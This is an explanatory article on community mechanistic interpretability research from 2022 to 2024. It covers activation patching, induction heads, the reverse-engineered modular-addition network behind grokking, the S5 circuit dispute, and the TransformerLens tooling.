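# Independent and community research in mechanistic interpretability, 2022 to 2024

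## What the field looked like in 2022 and what a newcomer had to know

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by identifying the computation its internal parts perform. A trained network is a long list of numbers, called weights, that an automatic training process adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can inspect them and every intermediate value (an activation) that the network computes on the way to an answer, but nobody knows in advance what any of these numbers mean. Researchers often compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

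At the start of 2022, very few people worked on mechanistic interpretability, and most of those who studied language models worked at one AI company, Anthropic. Earlier research had mostly concerned networks that classify images. Much of it appeared in the Circuits thread, a series in the online journal Distill that ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to the index page of its successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread. When Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that December, they knew of no comparable project on transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and other language models. All of them worked at Anthropic, as did everyone behind the March 2022 sequel, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Rob Wiblin, who later interviewed Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers, for the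 80,000 Hours podcast, estimated that the field had grown in five years from probably a handful of people to potentially hundreds.

The count depends on whom one includes. University groups had been intervening on activations since at least 2020, under names such as causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention, and the field's central experiment derives from their work. Still, the authorship of papers has clearly changed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field from January 2025, had authors from more than a dozen organisations, several of them small nonprofits.

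In 2022, a lack of tools kept outsiders away more than a lack of computing power did. The models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, and people could study small models in an ordinary programming notebook. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal program that Anthropic's team used for nearly all its interpretability experiments. The program let a researcher attach a short function to any named point inside a model to record or overwrite the value there. It was only about 1,000 lines long, but it depended on the company's own model code and infrastructure, and the write-up ends with an invitation to people at other AI labs who might want to build something similar. Nanda, who left Anthropic for independent research, found the open-source alternatives so frustrating that he wrote his own library, TransformerLens.

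Teaching material was fragmentary. Anthropic had released some exercises and a set of videos that it described as very rough informal talks. Nanda complained in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that the field's vocabulary was scattered across papers not designed as introductions. Two years later, Bereska and Gavves (2024) still found in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the most accessible introductions were blog posts and lists. Mentors were scarce because the field had only a handful of people, most of them employed full time at one firm. A lack of confidence may also have kept newcomers out. Nanda and Smith wrote in a guide for beginners that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required", though both were trying to recruit.

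*How-to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a tutorial from the winter 2022 round of the SERI MATS mentorship programme for newcomers to AI safety, promised to get readers doing practical research in a weekend. It assumed they already knew what the residual stream is, how attention layers and MLPs work, and how a model arrives at its predictions.

### The parts of a transformer

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Nanda said on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that "Eiffel Tower" splits into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". The model then predicts the next token at every position in the text at once, and each prediction can use only the token at that position and the ones before it.

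The model turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so that the vector at the end is a plain sum:

final vector = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

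Because the parts combine by addition, a researcher can ask what each one contributed. Much of the field's method rests on that.

Attention heads move information between positions. At the final token, "in", a head gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. It then copies information from those positions, in proportion to the weights, into the stream at "in". Elhage and colleagues showed that separate sets of parameters determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. A head's attention weights are easy to read but can mislead, as Nanda warned on AXRP. By the tenth layer, the stream at "Tower" may hold information that earlier heads brought there from other positions.

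MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each layer expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units called MLP neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each neuron and projects the result back into the stream. A plausible account of the running prompt is that heads gather "E", "iff" and "el" at the "Tower" position, neurons there supply the fact that the tower is in Paris, and later heads carry this fact to the end of the sentence. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness. One suspected cause is superposition. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by encoding features in overlapping combinations of neurons.

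At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

### Reading, removing and replacing activations

The least demanding experiment reads the model's activations without changing them. The logit lens takes the residual stream after a middle layer and multiplies it by the unembedding, skipping the remaining layers. On the running prompt, the top token might hypothetically be "the" after layer 2, "France" after layer 7 and "Paris" from layer 10 on. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post that presents it as an observation from working with GPT-2 and includes a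 notebook for readers to explore it. One weakness is that the unembedding fits the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the logit lens is correlational, so the appearance of "Paris" at layer 10 does not establish which component put it there.

Ablation tests whether a component matters by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checking how the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that the average is slightly easier to defend, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation doesn't show which part of a task a head serves. If an English prompt mentions a landmark and asks for a location, removing a head that handles the language, the landmark or the request for a location will damage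 the answer. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because in some models backup heads compensate for its loss. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite found that the backups restored about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. It needs a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in", and three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set them out as follows. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of a single head, with the saved value from the clean run. With invented logits:

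| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| Patched | 12.5 | 10.5 | 2 |

The usual score puts the patched run on a scale between the other two:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. This head's output alone moves the model three quarters of the way from Rome back to Paris. The researcher then repeats the third run for every head or layer and plots the scores. Scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes. In this example, a patched difference of −5 would give a score of −0.125, which indicates that the head pushes against the right answer.

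The score reflects only the difference between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about landmarks, so the experiment cannot detect components that handle English or landmarks in general. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show how the two methods can give different results. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only if heads A and B both do their part. Restoring either head alone does not bring back the answer, because the other still carries information about the Colosseum, so the first method misses both heads. Corrupting either head breaks the answer, so the second method finds both. If either head is enough by itself, the first method finds both and the second misses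 both.

In 2022 researchers had not settled on how to corrupt a prompt. In what they described as the first systematic comparison, Zhang and Nanda later tested two methods: adding random noise to the subject's tokens, and swapping the subject for a similar one. Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the early-middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a mid-sized public model. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak in those layers when they used noise, but when they swapped subjects it was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On another task, in the smallest GPT-2, the two methods picked out different sets of attention heads. Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping, arguing that noise gives the model inputs unlike its training data. Two beginners who copied different published recipes in 2022 could therefore have identified different parts of the same model as important.

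### Circuits and induction heads

The usual aim of patching is to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that carries out a particular behaviour. Nanda calls the term "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" in the glossary. Researchers who propose a circuit seldom claim that it is the smallest one that would work, but they should give some evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated test. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing is one such test.

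The best-known circuit in 2022 centered on the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Suppose a text has mentioned the Eiffel Tower and now reaches a second "E". At the earlier "iff", a previous-token head in a lower layer has written into the residual stream a record that the token before it was "E". From the new "E", the induction head looks for a position with that record, attends to "iff", and raises the logit of "iff" as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, and Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences to detect such heads. A one-layer model cannot have induction heads because they need the previous-token head's output.

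Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to make better predictions as a text gets longer. They studied 34 models and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but as only correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most of this ability in large models.

It was more encouraging for anyone with access only to small models that induction heads also appeared in larger ones. Researchers first found them in two-layer toy models and then, as Nanda said on AXRP in February 2023, in every transformer the team had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (weights). When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether findings from small models generally carry over to much larger ones, Nanda said he did not know and that induction heads were the main data anyone had.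 Much of the independent work of the next three years depended on such findings carrying over.

### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher is someone who works without a post at a company laboratory or university, usually on a grant, a stipend or savings. Community research includes independents as well as students and career changers on mentorship programmes, hackathon teams and small nonprofits. Most of them published openly and worked on models that anyone could download.

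The boundary between community and company research is not sharp. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with philanthropic funding and salaried staff, was hardly independent in the way a person living on savings is, but it counts as part of the community because it sold no AI models and trained outsiders in its methods. Academics count when they worked with independents, as Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, did on a paper with Nanda and others about a small arithmetic network. Work done wholly inside companies, such as the two Anthropic papers, does not. Affiliation lines can be misleading. The September 2023 paper by Zhang and Nanda lists Nanda as "Independent", although AXRP had announced in February that he was about to join DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Zhang, a Berkeley student, did the work as an intern at Google.

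### 2022 to 2024 in outline

- **December 2021 to March 2022:** Anthropic publishes its framework for transformers, the description of Garcon and the study of induction heads.
- **Second half of 2022:** Nanda, by now independent, releases the library that becomes TransformerLens and posts a first analysis of the arithmetic network on a forum.
- **Late 2022:** Redwood Research publishes a circuit study of GPT-2 and then causal scrubbing.
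- **Winter 2022 to 2023:** Redwood runs its residency, SERI MATS trains a winter cohort, Nanda publishes a list of 200 open problems, and Apart Research holds a hackathon for which Nanda writes the *mechanistic interpretability quickstart guide*.
- **2023:** Nanda joins DeepMind. The arithmetic paper appears at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where the TransformerLens gallery records it as a spotlight. Redwood turns to other work.
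- **2024:** Heimersheim and Nanda publish their advice on patching, Bereska and Gavves their review, and other researchers re-test the circuits of 2022.

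## Reverse-engineering a small network that learned modular addition

The network that Nanda and Tom Lieberum reverse-engineered in 2022 adds two whole numbers below 113 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. This is addition modulo 113, and it works like a clock face with 113 hours. The task drew attention only because small networks learn it in a peculiar way. Researchers at OpenAI had described this behavior a few months earlier but could not explain it.

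### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Each network was trained on part of a table and had to supply the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their best-known run, on division with half the table for training, the network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On unseen examples, it showed very little sign of beating chance for 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only near step one million. They called this sudden generalisation long after memorisation "grokking".

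They also found that weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights toward zero during training, more than halved the number of examples a network needed compared with most other adjustments they tried. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers tended to form circles. The experiments ran quickly on a single graphics processor, so anyone with one could follow up on these clues.

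Nanda was taking time off after leaving Anthropic, according to Nanda's blog post *Interlude*. Lieberum, also independent, got a one-layer transformer to grok and noticed that its internal values rose and fell in regular waves. Nanda then worked out what the waves were for. They published the result, with a notebook of code, on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, on 15 August 2022. In the post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), Nanda admits to starting the project on holiday out of curiosity and thinking of its relevance to AI safety afterwards. Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and Jess Smith, another independent, helped turn it into a paper, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023).

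The main network in the paper has a single transformer layer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Its input is the tokens "a b =", and it gives its answer at the equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of a and b. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They set weight decay at 1, a high value, and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training pairs. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400. Its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

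### Addition by rotation

The algorithm that Nanda found in the weights places the numbers 0 to p − 1 at equal steps around a circle, where p is 113 in the main network. A number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number, called the frequency, that sets how many times the full sequence goes around the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Because a full turn leads back to the start, the resulting angle represents the sum modulo p.

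Writing w for 2πk/p, the network proceeds as follows.

1. The embedding, the table that assigns each token its starting vector, supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number and cos(wb) and sin(wb) for the second. The network does not have to calculate a cosine, because it can store any value it likes for each of the 113 tokens.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these values and combine the products, in accordance with two identities from school trigonometry:

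   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so a weighted sum is enough.
4. The network adds up the results for a few frequencies, each with its own positive weight α:

   logit of c = sum over k of α × cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

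A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens exactly when c equals a + b modulo p, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

The arithmetic is easy to follow by hand for p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, where the answer should be 8 − 7 = 1. With k = 1, each step on the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43. The number 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give

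cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62

sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) ≈ 0.78

This is the point at 51.4 degrees, where the number 1 sits. The scores for all seven candidates, with equal weight on frequencies 1 and 2, are:

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
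| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, which scores 1.00 against 0.62 for the best wrong answer. Adding a second frequency widens the gap to 2.00 against 0.40, because a wrong answer that scores well on one wave tends to score badly on the other. The network needs multiple frequencies much more when it works with 113 numbers. A candidate 8 places away from the right answer then scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

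Step 2 is the hard step for a network, because networks add easily but have few ways to multiply two of their own values. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. If both vary as waves, the output contains products of waves. Two of the four heads work this way, and the other two mostly amplify the embedding. The MLP neurons also contribute products through ReLU, which turns negative values into zero.

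### How good the evidence is

Nanda started with the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of values as a mixture of waves, and did not guess the algorithm beforehand. For 113 values there are 56 possible frequencies, and an arbitrary embedding would contain all of them in roughly equal amounts. The trained embedding contained six, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

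The periodic weights were suggestive but might have been a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues also checked the later steps. If the network worked as proposed, the matrix that maps neurons to logits would depend on only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Ten such directions approximated the matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent. The neurons' output along those directions should match cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and these functions explained 93 to 98 per cent of its variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a single frequency. The formula in step 4 explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

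They then intervened on the network and measured its loss on the test pairs. The loss is near zero for confident, correct answers and about 4.7 for guessing evenly among 113 options.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with fitted wave formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the logits with the formula in step 4 | 0.00000005 |
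| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

The last row is strong evidence that the network depends on these frequencies, since without them it does worse than guessing. Oddly, in the third and fourth rows, a simplified version of the network beats the network itself, which suggests that the parts left out are noise. The explanation therefore fits an idealised network slightly better than the trained one, though both have perfect accuracy. Nanda later conceded that some details of this model remained unexplained.

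Chan repeated the analysis on other networks and found the same algorithm. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Two-layer networks and networks trained on addition modulo 53 or 109 also used the algorithm. The formula fit some networks much less closely. In one trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, it explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits.

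### What happens during the plateau

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could use saved copies of the network from earlier in training to measure its progress. They used the term "progress measure" for a number that changes smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), the term came from earlier work by Barak and others on a different toy problem.

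"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" defines two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, so it tracks the general algorithm without the memorised answers. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing those frequencies, so it tracks how well the network performs by memorisation alone.

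Nanda and colleagues named three phases of training: memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During memorisation, up to epoch 1,400, excluded loss falls together with ordinary training loss, and the network makes no use of the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the ordinary losses barely change, but excluded loss rises, so the network is relying more and more on the general algorithm, even for pairs it has memorised. Restricted loss starts to fall and the weights shrink. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrink sharply, the remains of the memorised solution disappear, and test loss plunges.

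On this evidence, the sudden jump in test accuracy is the end of a gradual process. The network had built most of the circuit before its test accuracy rose, but accuracy did not rise until the memorised answers stopped interfering. This counts heavily against the earlier idea that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it reaches one that generalises.

Researchers can compute these measures only if they already know which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues said they could not predict when the jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't require knowing the frequencies, though researchers still have to know that the sum a + b is what matters. This measure, the "Fourier fraction", is the share of the variation in a network's hidden features that depends only on that sum.

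Nanda and colleagues pointed to weight decay to explain why a network switches from memorisation to the general algorithm when both fit the training data perfectly. Weight decay constantly pushes the network toward small weights, and memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than the algorithm does, so it eventually favours the algorithm. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages complicated solutions). They also grokked only for a middle range of training set sizes. With 60 per cent of the pairs or more, a network generalised at once, and with 20 per cent or less it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

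The claim about regularisation fits poorly with the original discovery, because Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues suspected that sudden spikes in the loss, which other researchers had observed in such runs, act as hidden regularisation. In their own runs, Nanda and Lieberum traced the spikes largely to rounding. When the loss on an example drops below about 0.0000001, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the example in effect leaves the training set.

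Later explanations have mostly kept the emphasis on the size of the weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and others (2023) described a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account predicted two new behaviours that experiments then confirmed, which is better support than fitting curves that were already known. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised returns to memorising after further training on too little data. The same survey, from November 2026, still treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of progress measures.

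### The dispute over permutations

Addition modulo 113 is a simple example of a group, a set of operations that one can chain together and undo. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) asked whether networks learn other groups in the same way. The project began with a conversation at a party, and Bilal Chughtai carried it out on the SERI MATS programme. Its main test case was S5, the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The order of operations matters in S5, because swapping two objects and then rotating all five gives a different result from rotating first.

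Their proposed algorithm uses matrices in place of angles. A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. For each candidate c, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of c's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, called the trace, is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

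A group has a fixed set of basic representations. On S5, the main network used two, the "sign" representation, which records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" representation. Together they explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Ablating the product of the standard matrices raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. The evidence was weakest at the multiplication step. In the neurons for the standard representation, the matrix product accounted for 11.3 per cent of the variance, slightly less than the 12.1 per cent that the theory left unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues found that ablating the unexplained part did no harm, and suspected it was a side effect of multiplying with ReLU.

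Chughtai and colleagues also examined seven groups and two architectures, and trained 50 networks on S5 from different random starts. All the networks they examined in detail seemed to use the matrix algorithm, but networks with different starts varied in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers concluded that reverse-engineering one network is not enough to predict the circuits in another, even when the two have the same design and training data.

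Ten months later, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the S5 experiment exactly but found no matrix multiplication. In their account, each neuron checks whether the combined reordering belongs to a particular coset, roughly a set of reorderings that share some property, such as putting object 2 in place 4. Three of the four researchers worked at or with EleutherAI, a nonprofit that began as an online community of volunteers, and the fourth led research there.

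Object 2 ends up in place 4 if the first reordering puts it in the place that the second reordering moves to place 4, so the check needs only one place from each reordering. A neuron can compare them by assigning the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one reordering and the opposite values for the other. The sum is zero only when the places match. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those mismatches. The answers to all 25 checks, one for each combination of object and place, identify any reordering of five objects.

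The two theories are hard to tell apart. A quantity that depends only on where one object goes is a combination of a constant and entries of the standard representation's matrices. A neuron that checks cosets will therefore look like a "standard" neuron when researchers measure how much of its variance the standard representation explains. Ablating the standard representation would break either mechanism. Most of the numbers reported by Chughtai and colleagues are thus compatible with both accounts, but the exact values that Stander and colleagues read off individual neurons favour cosets. A plot in the first grokking paper was an early hint, because it shows clusters of permutations that are cosets in a network trained on S5. Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to find out why the interpretations diverged, and they wrote that it is very hard to be confident even in such a simple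 setting.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to combine the theories, partly during a later round of MATS. Their circuit relies on what they call a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. The members of such a set correspond to cosets, so both earlier papers had described part of the structure. Wu and colleagues also held their explanation to a stricter standard by using it to construct a compact proof, which guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network with less computing than trying every input. A vague or mistaken explanation tends to give a useless guarantee.

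### Which claims lasted

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and others, 2023) described a second way for networks to do modular addition. Instead of multiplying waves, as in step 2, a "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a+b)/2, so its direction gives the sum. Its distance from the centre depends on the difference between a and b, and when their points are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is too close to the centre to be much use. Small changes in design or training can decide which method a network learns. The finding that networks place numbers on circles has therefore held up better than the claim that they combine them in one particular way.

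Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly built on the circles. Nanda and Lieberum had asked in their post why a network settles on certain frequencies and not others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) answers this for a two-layer network without attention, where the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron adopts. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) shows a related network picking up frequencies one at a time, starting with the most prominent in its input. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a network with ReLU neurons and cosine weights gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof concerns weights set by formula, so it leaves open whether training will find this method.

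The same structure has also appeared in models trained on larger tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model to look up the values of variables and then add them. A neuron in the model's second layer matched the theoretical wave almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products of sines and cosines in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum.

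### Whether it applies to language models

The most direct link to language models is arithmetic. Nanda and Lieberum had wondered whether large models add using sine and cosine waves, and they warned that GPT-3 would be awkward to test because it splits long numbers into tokens of irregular length. *Alternating Gradient Flows* cites two later studies that observed similar Fourier features in large pre-trained models doing arithmetic. So some of what was found in the toy network also appears in real models, although finding similar features is much less than recovering a whole algorithm.

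Grokking probably has little to do with how large language models learn, as Nanda and Lieberum wrote in 2022. A network has to see the same few examples thousands of times to grok, whereas large models rarely see a text twice. They also conjectured that every circuit forms in its own abrupt jump and that the smooth learning curve of a large model is the sum of many such jumps. Their evidence included a small transformer that learned five-digit addition one output digit at a time, with a separate jump for each, and induction heads, which also appear abruptly. Nanda later wrote that the idea needed much more evidence from real models.

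That comment comes from a self-review that Nanda added beneath Nanda and Lieberum's post more than a year after it appeared. In the review, Nanda is proud of the work and blunt about the ways people overrate it. Nanda wrote that the techniques apply only to modular addition and closely related problems, that interpreting even a one-layer language model is far harder, and that more work on toy algorithms had little left to offer. Nanda thought the most important result was the proof that someone could recover an unexpected algorithm from trained weights at all.

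### Why newcomers copied it

Modular addition was an unusually convenient problem for beginners. The networks are tiny and train quickly enough that a free online notebook was sufficient. Anyone can check a network's output against ordinary arithmetic for all 12,769 input pairs, and beginners who got stuck could consult a complete worked solution with public code. The post recommended modular subtraction as a first project, listed further questions for people who wanted to enter the field, and advertised for a research assistant. Nanda's longer list of 200 open problems followed some months later.

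The dispute over S5 exposed a weakness in this appeal. Two careful teams agreed completely on what the network should output but disagreed about how it computed the answer, which the arithmetic does not show.

The response was large by the standards of the field. ICLR listed the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues as an oral presentation in its top 25 per cent. In the self-review, Nanda counted more than 100 citations in under a year, but noted that many only used the paper as evidence that the field existed. A Twitter thread about the work reached 300,000 views, and Nanda thought the thread had done more than the conference to make people aware of the work. At least one researcher Nanda later supervised at MATS had entered the field because of the work.

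Replicating the paper has since become an optional unit in ARENA, a course on technical AI safety. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, describes working through it with a fellow participant at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers, after their group had finished most of the course. They found it harder than the rest of the course.

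## Free software and small open models

A beginner could train the modular addition network from scratch in a free notebook. A model that writes English costs far more to train, so newcomers who wanted to study language depended on models that others had trained and released. Many ran these models on Google Colab, a service for running programming notebooks on Google's computers.

### What fits on a free graphics processor

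According to Fong (2023), in *The complete guide to Google Colab Compute Prices and Performance*, the free version of Colab included a T4, a graphics processor with 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory. To run at full speed, a model has to fit in that memory. GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the model's page on the main site for sharing model files. A parameter is ordinarily a 32-bit number, which takes up 4 bytes:

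124,000,000 × 4 bytes = 496,000,000 bytes, or about 0.5 GB

Hugging Face's *gpt2* lists a copy of exactly this size, 496 megabytes. Running the model also takes working space, for which the University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* adds 20 per cent as a rule of thumb. Users can shrink a model by storing each parameter in 16 or even 8 bits, without much loss of performance according to EleutherAI. The table compares the memory needed, including working space, for GPT-2 Small and a model a hundred times larger.

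| Bits per parameter | 124 million parameters | 12.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.6 GB | 59.5 GB |
| 16 | 0.3 GB | 29.8 GB |
| 8 | 0.15 GB | 14.9 GB |

GPT-2 Small at full precision takes up less than 4 per cent of a T4 GPU's memory. The larger model would need four T4s at full precision, and fits on one only at 8 bits, with about 1 GB to spare.

Interpretability researchers need spare memory because they save activations. Each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads produces one weight for every pair of positions in the text. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts, these weights take up 0.6 GB (144 × 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 bytes), more than the model itself. For a prompt of 15 tokens, they take up about 0.1 MB. Beginners still ran out of memory. One reader of forum user StefanHex's weekend tutorial posted a rewritten notebook because the original kept crashing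 on Colab.

Google doesn't guarantee free Colab users any particular resources, and its limits fluctuate, but the free GPU was still a T4 when McCormick (2024) updated *Colab GPUs Features & Pricing* in March 2026.

### TransformerLens

Nanda's library TransformerLens, first released as EasyTransformer, gave outsiders a substitute for Anthropic's internal tools. It names every intermediate value in a model. The attention weights in the first layer, for instance, are `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. As with Anthropic's Garcon, a user can attach a short function, called a hook, to any of these names to record or replace the value. PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks, also has hooks, but they attach to whole layers, which makes it awkward to reach a value inside one. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses a hook to zero one attention head in GPT-2 Small's first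 layer, which raises the loss on a sample sentence from 4.00 to 5.45.

In simplified code, the Eiffel Tower patching experiment looks like this:

```
clean_logits, saved = model.run_with_cache("The Eiffel Tower is in")

for layer in all_layers:
    for head in all_heads:

        def patch(activation, hook):
            activation[last_position, head] = saved[hook.name][last_position, head]
            return activation

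        logits = model.run_with_hooks("The Colosseum is in",
                                      hooks = [(head_outputs(layer), patch)])
        result[layer, head] = logits["Paris"] - logits["Rome"]
```

The first line does the clean run. The loops then make 144 patched runs, one for each head, in which `patch` overwrites that head's output. It does so only at the final token because the two prompts have different numbers of tokens. Researchers who want to patch every position choose prompts of equal length.

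TransformerLens also gives many models the same interface. Organisations publish models with different code and different names for the same parts, and the library loads them all into one implementation, so an experiment written for GPT-2 will run on another model once the user changes the model's name. Nanda demonstrates this by repeating a search for induction heads on DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with half as many layers.

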